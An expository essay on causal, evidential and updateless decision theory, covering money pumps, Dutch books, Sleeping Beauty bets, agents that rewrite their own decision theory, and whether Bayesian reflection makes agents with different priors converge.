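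An older argument against CDT does not involve a predictor. Physicists can prepare entangled particles, whose measured properties correlate in ways that are hard to explain by ordinary causes. Cavalcanti (2009) argues in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that an agent who follows CDT and gives any credence to certain causal accounts of these correlations should bet against quantum mechanics in some feasible experiments, whatever evidence she has gathered. He allows that CDT might survive this argument, but then rational bets would depend on which causal account is true.

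A defender of CDT can also accept the loss, on the grounds that CDT agents already favour committing to one box before Newcomb's predictor acts and taking both afterwards, when they can no longer influence the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction came before both choices. His view of the purchase changes only because it has become the choice he faces.

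Causal theorists could also modify CDT, and several modifications fail:

- Requiring a ratifiable option doesn't help, because there isn't one. Whichever box the buyer expects to take, the other looks better, and if he expects to take neither, he should think that both are full.
- Arntzenius would have an agent adjust her confidence in each act until she has no further reason to change it. A buyer who is 50% confident of taking each box has reached that point, since each then looks worth $0.50 more than its price. Whichever one he picks up will still lose him $0.25 on average.
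- A CDT agent could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, because planning to buy nothing is better. But if the seller makes only Tuesday's offer, he has no earlier choice from which to plan, and he buys a box.

One modification of CDT leads the buyer to decline both boxes. If he is too unsure of the prediction to settle on a single set of probabilities, he could consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Neither box is then worth $1 to him. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since doing so pays $1,000 more on every set. Spencer's rule, which recommends taking the envelope in the Frustrater problem, should also recommend declining the boxes, for similar reasons. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case devastating for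 orthodox CDT, but they acknowledge that this kind of revision could preserve two-boxing.

### Evidential agents who pay

Lewis objected that EDT recommends managing the news, but Newcomb's problem is a poor example of this fault. Isaacs points out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that FDT also takes one box, and that FDT's flaws don't include a wish to avoid bad news. Critics of EDT therefore need cases in which the agent clearly loses money because of EDT's concern with evidence.

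Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case they call evidential blackmail. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and he predicts the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts it will refuse. The message explains all this.

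An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying cannot prevent a scandal. The expected losses of the two policies are:

Always pay: 0.996 × $100m + 0.004 × $150m = $100.2m

Always refuse: 0.004 × $150m = $0.6m

A CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent would also have chosen to be a refuser before the message came, because its policy is no evidence of whether there is a scandal. But this case needs a far better predictor than the adversarial offer does. If the researcher sometimes made mistakes, a refuser who received the message might have been mistaken for a payer. With a scandal this unlikely, EDT recommends paying only if the researcher predicts correctly more than about 99.8% of the time.

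Soares and Fallenstein pair this with a case against CDT. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays. An EDT agent would pay too, since it already knows about the virus. The case therefore gives neither agent a reason to adopt the other's theory.

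Arntzenius describes a bettor, Mary, who steadily loses money. She bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it.

According to EDT, Mary should back the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. She should also back them if she hears that she will win, because winning $2 is better than winning $1.

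| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90% of games, wins $1 | 10% of games, loses $2 | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10% of games, wins $2 | 90% of games, loses $1 | −$0.70 |

Arntzenius says that a CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and makes money. He has to assume that she has no idea which bet she is about to place. If she expected to bet on the Yankees and heard that she would lose, she could infer that the Red Sox would win, and would want to switch.

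In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) reply that the example is subtly incoherent, using the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts. The table suggests how this could matter. Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always do $1 better, but Yankees backers are richer overall because they more often hear good news. This resembles the two-boxers' complaint that one-boxers are richer only because they choose in richer rooms, so a causal theorist who relies on that complaint should hesitate to use Mary's losses against EDT.

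### A fair coin and a light

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, designed a case in which nobody can blame the rooms. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can choose to have it for free or to pay $3,000 for it. Paying gets her nothing extra. After the coin toss, a reliable predictor guesses whether she will pay, and sets a light as follows:

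| | Predicted that she takes it free | Predicted that she pays $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | On or off at random |
| Bill in the box | On or off at random | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before she decides, or give up $2,000 to avoid seeing it. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

Suppose an EDT agent looks and sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor probably expected her to, and when it expects payment, the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill. With a 99% accurate predictor, paying is worth $2,900 to her and not paying is worth $2,700. If the light is off, the figures are −$3,700 and −$3,900, so she pays in both cases.

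Before looking, though, she knows that she would gain $1,000 on average by taking the box for free and lose $2,000 on average by paying for it. So she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. This isn't strictly a Dutch book, because she can still come out ahead if the coin lands in her favour. But however it lands, she ends up with $2,000 less than the CDT agent. Like the agent who pays $0.20 in the adversarial offer, she pays to prevent her own next choice.

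Ahmed (2020) replied that the comparison is unfair because the EDT and CDT agents start in different positions. At the first stage, each has evidence that she will follow her own theory later. Weatherson (2024) answers in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If this difference undermines Wells's argument, it also undermines the evidentialists' argument from winnings.

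Weatherson then offers a game that avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees how a fair coin landed and says "up" or "down". A demon, who has already predicted her strategy, hears her answer and guesses the coin. The player's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

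After heads, every theory recommends answering "up". After tails, an EDT agent answers "down", because she expects the demon to have predicted it and to guess tails, which gives her 44. But the demon can now tell from her predicted answers how the coin landed, so she never gets the 400, and she averages 42. A causal theory that Gallow has defended recommends "up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing about the coin and guesses at random, so an agent who follows this theory averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. After tails, the two agents choose with the same beliefs about everything except what they are about to do.

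Not every version of CDT wins this game. Weatherson counts four families of causal theory, and agents who follow the family that includes Arntzenius's choose "down" and earn 42. Who wins also depends on the 400 payoff, which is irrelevant to the choice after tails. If it were below 60, the EDT agent would have the higher average, although neither player would choose differently. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists shouldn't argue from winnings, but he doesn't present the game as a refutation of EDT.

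### Bets for Sleeping Beauty

EDT agents can also face a strict Dutch book without any predictor. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, she doesn't know which waking it is, a kind of uncertainty philosophers call self-locating. "Thirders" say she should now give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of such wakings follow heads, while "halfers" say she should keep it at 1/2.

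A simple pair of bets shows how a thirder who follows EDT can get into trouble. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty $13 if the coin lands heads, in return for $12 if it lands tails. She accepts, because the bet is worth $0.50 on average. At every waking, he offers to pay her $5 if the coin landed tails, in return for $15 if it landed heads. Her wakings are exactly alike, so accepting now is evidence that she accepts at any other waking too. By her calculation, the waking bet is worth:

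1/3 × (−$15) + 2/3 × ($5 + $5) = $1.67

So she accepts it. If the coin lands heads, she wins $13 and loses $15, and if it lands tails, she wins $10 and loses $12, so she loses $2 either way. By the standard she used on Sunday, she mistakenly counts the second waking twice, once in her probability for tails and again in her winnings. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the $5 that her present choice causes, so she values the waking bet at −$1.67 and refuses it.

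A halfer who follows EDT also refuses these bets, but combining the two views may not protect against every Dutch book. In 2015, Conitzer published a more elaborate variant that he argues also works against halfers. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite it as one of several cases in which EDT is inconsistent over time.

The bookmaker must offer the waking bets whether or not Beauty accepts Sunday's bet. If he offered them only after she accepted it, she could foresee losing $2 and refuse the first bet.

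### What a sure loss presupposes

The arguments differ in what they assume about prediction, about the number of choices and about what the agent can foresee.

| Case | Who loses | Prediction | Choices and foresight | Who calls it a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial offer | CDT | Better than chance | One choice; the buyer knows the rules | EDT, and CDT before and after the purchase |
| The same with Monday's offer | CDT | Better than chance on Tuesday's choice | Two choices; he foresees the second and cannot commit | EDT; on Monday, CDT blames Tuesday's purchase |
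| Evidential blackmail | EDT | Nearly perfect | One choice; no chance to commit before the message | CDT, and EDT before the message |
| Baseball bets | EDT | Perfect, about bets and games | Many bets; the CDT agent doesn't foresee her own | CDT, and EDT before the announcement |
| Wells's coin and light | EDT | Reliable | Two choices; she foresees the second and cannot commit | CDT, and EDT before seeing the light |
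| Sleeping Beauty bets | EDT, for thirders | None | Several choices; memory loss | CDT, and EDT on Sunday |

In every row, the costly choice is acceptable under the losing theory when the agent makes it but unacceptable at some other time. The arguments therefore rely on the assumption that an agent's choices at different times should be consistent with each other. The buyer on Monday might reject this assumption, saying that he never had the option of refusing both offers, because he couldn't make himself refuse on Tuesday, and that paying $0.20 was the best he could do.

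Wells considers the same defence on behalf of EDT, that its followers lose only because they cannot bind themselves to a plan. He replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, yet they do better in his case. He accepts that a bad result shouldn't count against a theory if every theory needs binding to avoid it, but CDT avoids the $2,000 fee without binding. His reply is good, but it works equally well against CDT, because EDT agents keep their $0.20 even though they cannot bind themselves on Monday.

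Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives a similar argument against CDT. Demski notes that both theories are inconsistent over time, though only CDT is open to his kind of Dutch book, and says he isn't sure how persuasive that should be. His doubt seems reasonable, since the fee in Wells's case is just as avoidable as a loss in a Dutch book, and it is hard to see why only the Dutch book loss should matter.

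UDT avoids all the losses in the table if refusing is possible from the start. Because it ranks whole policies, it cannot rank one that is sure to lose money above one that refuses everything. But ranking whole policies also makes its followers pay Omega $100 after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging. Someone who thinks that payment is absurd could reasonably prefer to be exploitable in rare cases.

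### Switching, patching or avoiding the seller

A CDT agent who reflected on the adversarial offer would have a reason to change something, because on Monday she can see, by her own theory, that Tuesday's purchase is a bad deal. She would have much less reason to adopt EDT, because she would stop losing money to this seller and start losing it to the blackmailer. An EDT agent who reflected on Wells's case would have the same reason not to adopt CDT.

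For an agent who seldom meets such people, the easiest response is to avoid them or to carry a coin whose tosses they cannot predict. Either theory would recommend this in advance, so the agent need not change theories. This response becomes less practical if sellers learn which agents they can exploit and seek them out. An agent who could rewrite herself might remove the weakness instead.

An agent who couldn't avoid the seller would probably revise her theory, as causal theorists have done after earlier hard cases. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, imagines a two-boxer who is challenged about her poverty and arrives at a new causal theory, on which rational agents create more wealth in the long run even if they don't end up with more. A buyer who judged each option by the set of probabilities least favorable to it would likewise refuse the boxes and remain a two-boxer.

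An exploited agent would switch to a different kind of theory only if she cared more about sticking to a good plan than about making the best choice at each moment. Such an agent might end up with something like UDT whether she began with CDT or EDT. An agent with the opposite priority could understand every argument in the table, stop buying boxes from the seller, and still disagree with the first agent about counterfactual mugging.

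## Where agents that rewrite their own decision theory end up

An agent that keeps losing money because of its decision theory might, if it can edit its own program, replace the theory with another. It has to choose the replacement somehow, and the only theory it has for making choices is the one it may be about to discard. What it chooses depends on that theory, on when it makes the change and on what it believes:

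R(T, t, P) = T′

Here T is the agent's present theory, t is the time, T′ is the theory that T recommends adopting, and P is the probability distribution that T uses. For CDT and EDT, P reflects everything the agent has learned by time t, and for UDT it is the agent's prior. If T′ is the same as T, the agent has no reason to change, and T is a fixed point. Otherwise the agent adopts T′, which may recommend a further change, and so on.

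For agents to converge in this way, different starting points must lead to the same fixed point. If there are several fixed points, where an agent ends up may depend on where it started, just as the hollow where a marble settles in an egg tray depends on where it was dropped.

Rewriting is narrower than idealised reflection, because the agent judges every candidate theory by its current one and never considers whether objections to its current theory are sound. But rewriting is well defined enough to analyse step by step.

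### Theories that fail to recommend themselves

Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can apply a decision theory to the question of whether to use it. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) makes this precise by comparing complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent might meet. A theory is self-recommending if the strategy its followers carry out is among those it ranks highest. Meacham leaves out agents who expect to forget things, change their values or lapse from the theory. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget it before she can bet, would do better with the rule "always bet on heads" than with EDT. EDT does worse here because her later beliefs will be worse than her present ones, not because the theory is flawed.

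Even excluding those agents, EDT fails the test when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Agents that follow EDT usually get $1,000, but by EDT's own calculation, a strategy of always leaving the $1,000 behind is worth about $1 million.

CDT fails in a case without any predictor, which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne devised. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces she loses her place in Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so taking each one leaves her slightly better off whatever she does about the rest. A CDT agent therefore takes them all and ends with −9. A strategy of taking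 the first hundred and stopping is worth almost 1, and CDT ranks it far above the strategy that CDT's followers carry out. (An EDT agent who treats her choices about the pieces as independent of one another does no better.)

### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein use a four-stage case to show how CDT's advice about rewriting depends on timing. An artificial agent will play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

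| Stage | What happens | What CDT recommends, if the agent still follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may rewrite its program | Rewrite it to cooperate |
| 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| 3 | Each of the two agents may rewrite its own program | Leave it alone |
| 4 | They play the prisoner's dilemma | Defect |

At stage 1, any change the agent makes will end up in both programs, because the copying comes later. If it keeps CDT, both programs will defect and it will get 1. If it adds an instruction to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. The copy's cooperation would be a causal effect of the agent's choice, so CDT recommends the change.

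Suppose the agent misses that chance. At stage 3 the other program already exists, and nothing the agent does to its own will alter it. Let p be the agent's probability that the other will cooperate. Then:

Rewrite to cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Stay a defector: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Staying a defector is better by 1 for every value of p, so the agent doesn't change its program. The other agent reasons the same way, and each gets 1. An EDT agent has nothing to fix at either stage, because it would cooperate at stage 4 anyway.

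The agent wants the same things at stage 3 as at stage 1, but CDT treats the opponent's program as an effect of the agent's choice at stage 1 and as fixed by stage 3. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently, its optimisation target. They say that a CDT agent's target drifts over time. At stage 1 the agent can foresee the drift, and CDT recommends paying up to the 1 unit at stake to prevent it.

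CDT recommends whichever program has the best effects. In this case that program cooperates, because Soares and Fallenstein assume that the two agents will act identically. If the program could tell whether it was the original or the copy, and the agent cared only about the original's winnings, then at stage 1 CDT would recommend a program that defects as the original and cooperates as the copy, for a payoff of 3. So the case does not show that CDT recommends becoming cooperative in general.

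### The successor that CDT builds

More generally, Soares and Fallenstein say that at time t, CDT recommends that the agent commit to doing, from then on, whatever would have been best by the causal standard as it stood at t. People call the resulting agent son-of-CDT.

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on Tuesday and will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor studied the agent's program on Monday, worked out what it would turn itself into, and filled its boxes accordingly. The other will study the new program on Wednesday. What the agent writes on Tuesday affects what the second predictor finds, so the successor takes one box from that predictor and probably gets $1,000,000. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can affect the boxes filled on Monday, so the successor takes both boxes from the first predictor and probably gets $1,000. The successor treats the predictors differently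 only because of the dates, even if it knows they are equally accurate.

If the same agent had rewritten itself on Sunday, its successor would have taken one box from each predictor. CDT therefore leads to a family of successors, one for each time at which an agent might rewrite itself. The differences between them persist through further rewrites. *Son of CDT*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the moment at which the CDT agent wrote the code as having "magical significance" for the successor, and notes that any agents the successor builds will inherit the same moment. An agent descended from Tuesday's rewrite will still take both of Monday's boxes after any number of generations, so each member of the family is a fixed point. If two CDT agents have identical beliefs and values but one gains access to its own program a few days before the other, they can reflect in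 this way forever and still disagree about how to respond to a prediction made in between.

The disagreement could keep mattering even if old predictions became rarer. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone who kept a copy of the agent's original program can use it at any later time to create a new problem based on the agent as it was before the rewrite.

### Retro Blackmail

Their example is a variant of the virus case from the discussion of money pumps, in which a researcher releases a virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay him $100 million to deactivate it. The virus would otherwise cost the agent $150 million. In this version, the researcher already has the CDT agent's original program, and the agent knows this. The agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account when predicting whether the agent will pay.

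The agent considers a patch that would make it refuse all such demands:

| | Researcher predicts refusal, no virus | Researcher predicts payment, virus released |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| Agent does not install it | $0 | −$100 million |

The researcher bases his prediction on the original program, which he already has. By the causal standard, installing the patch cannot change the column, and in the second column the patch costs an extra $50 million. So the agent doesn't install it, the researcher foresees this, and the agent pays $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that if the agent were certain the researcher would predict payment, it would even spend $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the patch. It would then lose $149 million in all, whereas an agent disposed to install the patch would never have received the demand.

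Son-of-CDT pays for the same reason. Its original program was already fixed when the agent came into existence, so the agent can never rewrite itself early enough. Choosing policies instead of single acts, while still comparing them by their causal effects, would protect it from a blackmailer who studies its program later, but not from one who relies on the original. An agent that follows UDT or FDT refuses to pay because it reasons that the program the researcher has will reach the same conclusion it does.

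A defender of CDT could answer that if the researcher predicts by running the program, an agent that receives the demand might be inside his test. Suppose the agent gives this a probability of r and cares about the real agent's money either way. If it is in the test, refusing saves the real agent $100 million, because the researcher won't release the virus. If it is the real agent, refusing costs $50 million. CDT then recommends refusing when r × 100 is greater than (1 − r) × 50, which is when r is above one-third. This answer works only if the researcher runs the program in enough detail for the agent to mistake the test for reality. If he instead reads the code and proves a theorem about it, the agent has no such doubt.

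### Three starting points and four problems

Suppose a CDT agent, an EDT agent and a UDT agent each use their current decision theory to decide how to rewrite themselves. The table shows what their successors do in four problems. None of the three agents has seen inside any boxes. The UDT agent's prior dates from before the coin toss, and it treats a prediction as depending on its own program, no matter when the prediction was made.

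| Problem | Started with CDT | Started with EDT | Started with UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, prediction made after the rewrite | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction made before the rewrite | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Evidential blackmail still to come | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, agent has already seen tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

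All three successors take one box in Newcomb's problem if the prediction is made after the rewrite. The CDT agent wants to cause the box to be full, while the EDT agent treats its own policy as evidence that the box will be full. All three also refuse evidential blackmail, because before any message arrives, even EDT recommends becoming an agent that refuses.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction on Monday and the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. An EDT agent will turn itself into a one-boxer, because doing so is evidence that the predictor foresaw the change and filled the box. A CDT agent sees no point in this, since the change can't affect what is already in the box, so it keeps two-boxing.

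In the last row, the UDT agent differs from the other two, which have already learned that the coin landed tails. If neither had yet seen the coin, the EDT agent would commit to paying, but the CDT agent would do so only if Omega had not yet made its prediction. So what an EDT or CDT agent has already learned limits its successor, and a CDT agent's successor is also limited by predictions already made.

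The smoking lesion problem may add another disagreement. A CDT agent's successor smokes. An EDT agent has to consider whether choosing a policy of smoking would be evidence that it already has the lesion. If it would be, EDT recommends a policy of abstaining, so the agent's successor abstains just as the agent itself would have.

Agents that can rewrite themselves early in life have strong reasons to become alike in how they handle the future. But they still differ in how they treat correlations and evidence that predate the change. Their agreement about the future may be what matters for many practical purposes, but it doesn't mean they share a decision theory.

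### Updateless theories as fixed points

UDT's defenders have long said that agents who follow it don't need to rewrite themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) offer what they call a proof sketch of this claim. They consider the version of UDT that ranks whole policies by expected utility from the prior. Some policies include acts of rewriting, such as a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron. For each such policy f, another policy, eff(f), produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. Under eff(f), the robot goes through the motions with the soldering iron and then acts as the altered robot would have acted.

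The proof assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does:

E(u | f) = E(u | eff(f))

Here E(u | f) is the agent's expected utility given that its policy is f. Since UDT already ranks eff(f) along with every other policy, a policy that involves rewriting can tie for the highest expected utility but can never be the only one to reach it. So a UDT agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Some assumption of fairness is unavoidable, because if someone paid a large sum to every agent that picked its acts in alphabetical order, almost any theory would recommend becoming such an agent.

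Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every future choice and no realistic agent could carry it out. Wei Dai's original version of UDT chooses one act at a time, which is more practical but less stable. They illustrate this with an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told that it is on its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If its prior makes it likely that it chooses red on the other turn, it will choose red on this one, and it can end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that ranks whole policies. To show that the original version is stable, Demski and colleagues first assume that the agent never falls into traps like this, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

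If the theorem holds, a UDT agent that reflects in this way will keep using UDT. The theorem leaves open whether agents that start with other decision theories would ever adopt it. The proof also works for any prior, so each prior yields a different fixed point. It doesn't depend on scoring policies by conditional expectation. An agent that scored policies by their causal effects, as judged from one fixed date, would also have no reason to rewrite itself, provided that it gave the same score to policies with the same outward behaviour.

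A proposal of Meacham's shows how two such fixed points can differ. Under his committal decision theory, an agent does what it would once have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever considered the matter. It follows the strategy s with the highest value of

Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where w ranges over ways the world could be, iu is the agent's initial utilities, and ic(w : s) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that it follows s. One can read that supposition evidentially or causally, and Meacham regards the theory as suitably self-recommending. Suppose that a predictor filled Newcomb's boxes before the agent was born. On the evidential reading it takes one box. On the causal reading it takes both, since nothing it could ever have bound itself to do would have affected them. Each version is stable, so rewriting will never bring their followers to agree about this case.

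### Whether evidential and updateless agents meet

Convergence looks more likely for agents that start with EDT or UDT, since their successors differ only in the last row of the table. An EDT agent that rewrote itself before learning anything would become an updateless agent with its initial prior. Whether it would match another updateless agent depends on choices that UDT leaves open.

One of them is the prior. Meacham lists three candidates for the initial probabilities in his theory: those the agent in fact started with, those it ought to have had with no evidence, and those of an ideal subject in its situation. Some philosophers think that only one set of probabilities is rational without evidence. If they are right, the second candidate would give every agent the same standpoint. But an EDT agent that has already seen the coin land tails would need some other reason to rewrite itself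 to adopt that standpoint, because according to EDT it would lose $100 and gain nothing by doing so.

The policy an agent ends up with also depends on when it rewrites itself. Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Tuesday and announces tails on Wednesday. An EDT agent that rewrote itself on Monday will pay when Omega asks, but one with the same prior and values that couldn't access its program until Thursday will refuse. Neither will ever have a reason to adopt the other's policy.

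UDT has a harder problem with facts that an agent can work out by thinking. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega pays $10,000 to agents who would have handed over $100 had it been odd. An agent that picks its policy before computing the digit gives each case a probability of one-half and decides to pay, but an agent that first computes the digit and finds it is odd decides to refuse. Ranking policies takes computation, and UDT doesn't specify how much an agent may do before it chooses.

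An agent can do worse by computing more. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A person who has heard that her opponent is a UDT agent and a very accurate predictor writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees the 9, and writes 1, its best reply. If she had known that the agent would choose a number without simulating her, she would have had no reason to try this.

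Yet an agent that thinks too little before settling on a policy may choose a terrible one, because its guesses about what it has not worked out will be poor. Nobody has found a principled point at which to stop thinking, and the problem is worse when rivals might commit first. So EDT and UDT agents may well end up with theories of the same general form, under which the agent follows the policy that looked best from some early standpoint, but nothing in the rewriting process makes them choose the same standpoint.

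### Whether instability counts against a theory

Soares and Fallenstein draw the practical conclusion that designers cannot build a CDT agent and rely on it to repair its own decision theory, and their examples support this. It is less clear that CDT's instability counts against it as a criterion of rightness. Like the engineer who builds a one-boxing machine, someone who accepts CDT as that criterion can say that rewriting the program at stage 1 was rational, and that the resulting cooperation at stage 4 was irrational but worth arranging.

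A critic might answer that people like CDT because it never tells them to do something that will definitely leave them worse off. Son-of-CDT gives up that feature for predictions made after a certain date and keeps it for earlier ones, where it mostly loses money. The critic might add that an agent willing to go that far should adopt UDT and drop the date. But dropping the date would have no good effects by CDT's standards, and a believer in CDT need not think the best procedure is elegant. The critic's complaint is strongest against someone who valued CDT as a procedure.

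Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, a response similar to the defence of EDT that Wells considered. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle. On this principle, bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. CDT and EDT would then both pass the test of self-recommendation, because their followers would bind themselves in advance wherever it helped. Meacham rejects the principle because telling Eve that she would have been fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would have been fine in a different situation. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice by pointing out that its followers aren't omniscient.

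The dispute over the principle matters less for agents that can edit their own programs, because they can bind their future choices. They pass the test by making the edit, and afterwards they no longer choose as an unmodified follower of CDT or EDT would.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a theory is correct, because bad rules can pass it. Take the rule "keep this rule whenever you have a choice about it, and otherwise pick the first option in alphabetical order". It always recommends itself, but it is a terrible way to choose. Meacham claims only that self-recommendation is a point in a theory's favour, to be weighed against others, and he admits that his own proposal has odd results. He imagines an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. Under CDT and EDT, she should stay at home. Under the committal theory, she should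 go, because the best complete strategy is to go and not drink, even though she doesn't believe she will stick to it. Anyone who finds that advice worse than CDT's instability can accept Meacham's way of weighing theories and still prefer CDT.

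## Reflection from different priors and under uncertainty between theories

An agent that rewrites its own program judges every candidate theory by the one it already has. A person who reflects can also gather evidence and come to doubt her own theory. Evidence and doubt sometimes reduce the differences between agents who started with different views, but only under conditions that mostly don't hold in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

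### When shared evidence produces agreement

Ann and Bob watch someone toss a coin that lands heads either 50% or 80% of the time. Ann is 90% confident that the coin is fair, and Bob is 90% confident that it is biased. Both update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicted the data. Suppose 16 of the first 20 tosses land heads. That result is about 47 times as likely if the coin is biased, so Ann's confidence in bias rises from 10% to 84%, and Bob's rises from 90% to 99.8%. If 16 of the next 20 tosses also land heads, both will be more than 99% confident.

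In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. In plain terms, agents who share evidence come to agree if neither rules out what the other allows. More exactly, suppose that two agents with probabilities P and Q keep receiving the same evidence, and that it eventually settles every question they have opinions about. Suppose also that P gives zero probability to every event to which Q gives zero probability. (P is then "absolutely continuous" with respect to Q.) The first agent should then be certain, or at least give probability 1, that the largest gap between their opinions,

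max over all events A of |P(A | evidence so far) − Q(A | evidence so far)|

will shrink towards zero. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, both agents should expect this if the condition holds in both directions. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe such agents as agreeing on which events are possible. Someone who began by giving the biased coin a probability of zero would never join Ann and Bob, however many heads she saw.

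Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality doesn't require the condition. When there is a continuum of possibilities, every agent has to give zero probability to some of them, and no principle determines which. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes many cases in which agents come to agree about the near future without meeting the condition, but that is a weaker kind of agreement.

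Real agents also have only finite evidence, and it can make their opinions diverge. In an example Nielsen and Stewart use, one person thinks a claim G is 10% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely. Someone will toss a fair coin, and both consider the event that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Both give this event a probability of 50%. If they see heads, the first person's probability for the event drops to 10% and the second's rises to 90%, though neither has made a mistake.

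### No observation separates the theories

The theorem covers only questions that the evidence eventually settles, and "which decision theory is correct?" doesn't seem to be one. Believers in CDT and EDT already expect the same results from Newcomb's problem. If E is any run of such results, and "CDT" and "EDT" stand for the claims that those theories are correct, then:

P(CDT | E) / P(EDT | E) = P(CDT) / P(EDT) × P(E | CDT) / P(E | EDT)

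The last fraction was about 47 for the two hypotheses about the coin. Here it is 1, so the odds stay where they started.

An agent could treat some observations as evidence about which decision theory is correct. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a woman called Sophie who treats typical people's choices in Newcomb's problem as good evidence of this kind. But a causal theorist who thinks most people reason badly about the problem would give those choices no weight, and no further observation would settle which of them was right to do so. Arguments could change their minds, but the theorem doesn't cover that possibility, because it assumes agents who have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs.

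The theorem is even less help to followers of UDT, who would still choose according to their priors after they agreed about every fact.

### Followers of one theory who disagree about correlations

Even agents who all accept EDT may disagree about what it recommends. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the existence of other agents whose decisions correlate with an altruist's changes the stakes of her decision under EDT but not under CDT.

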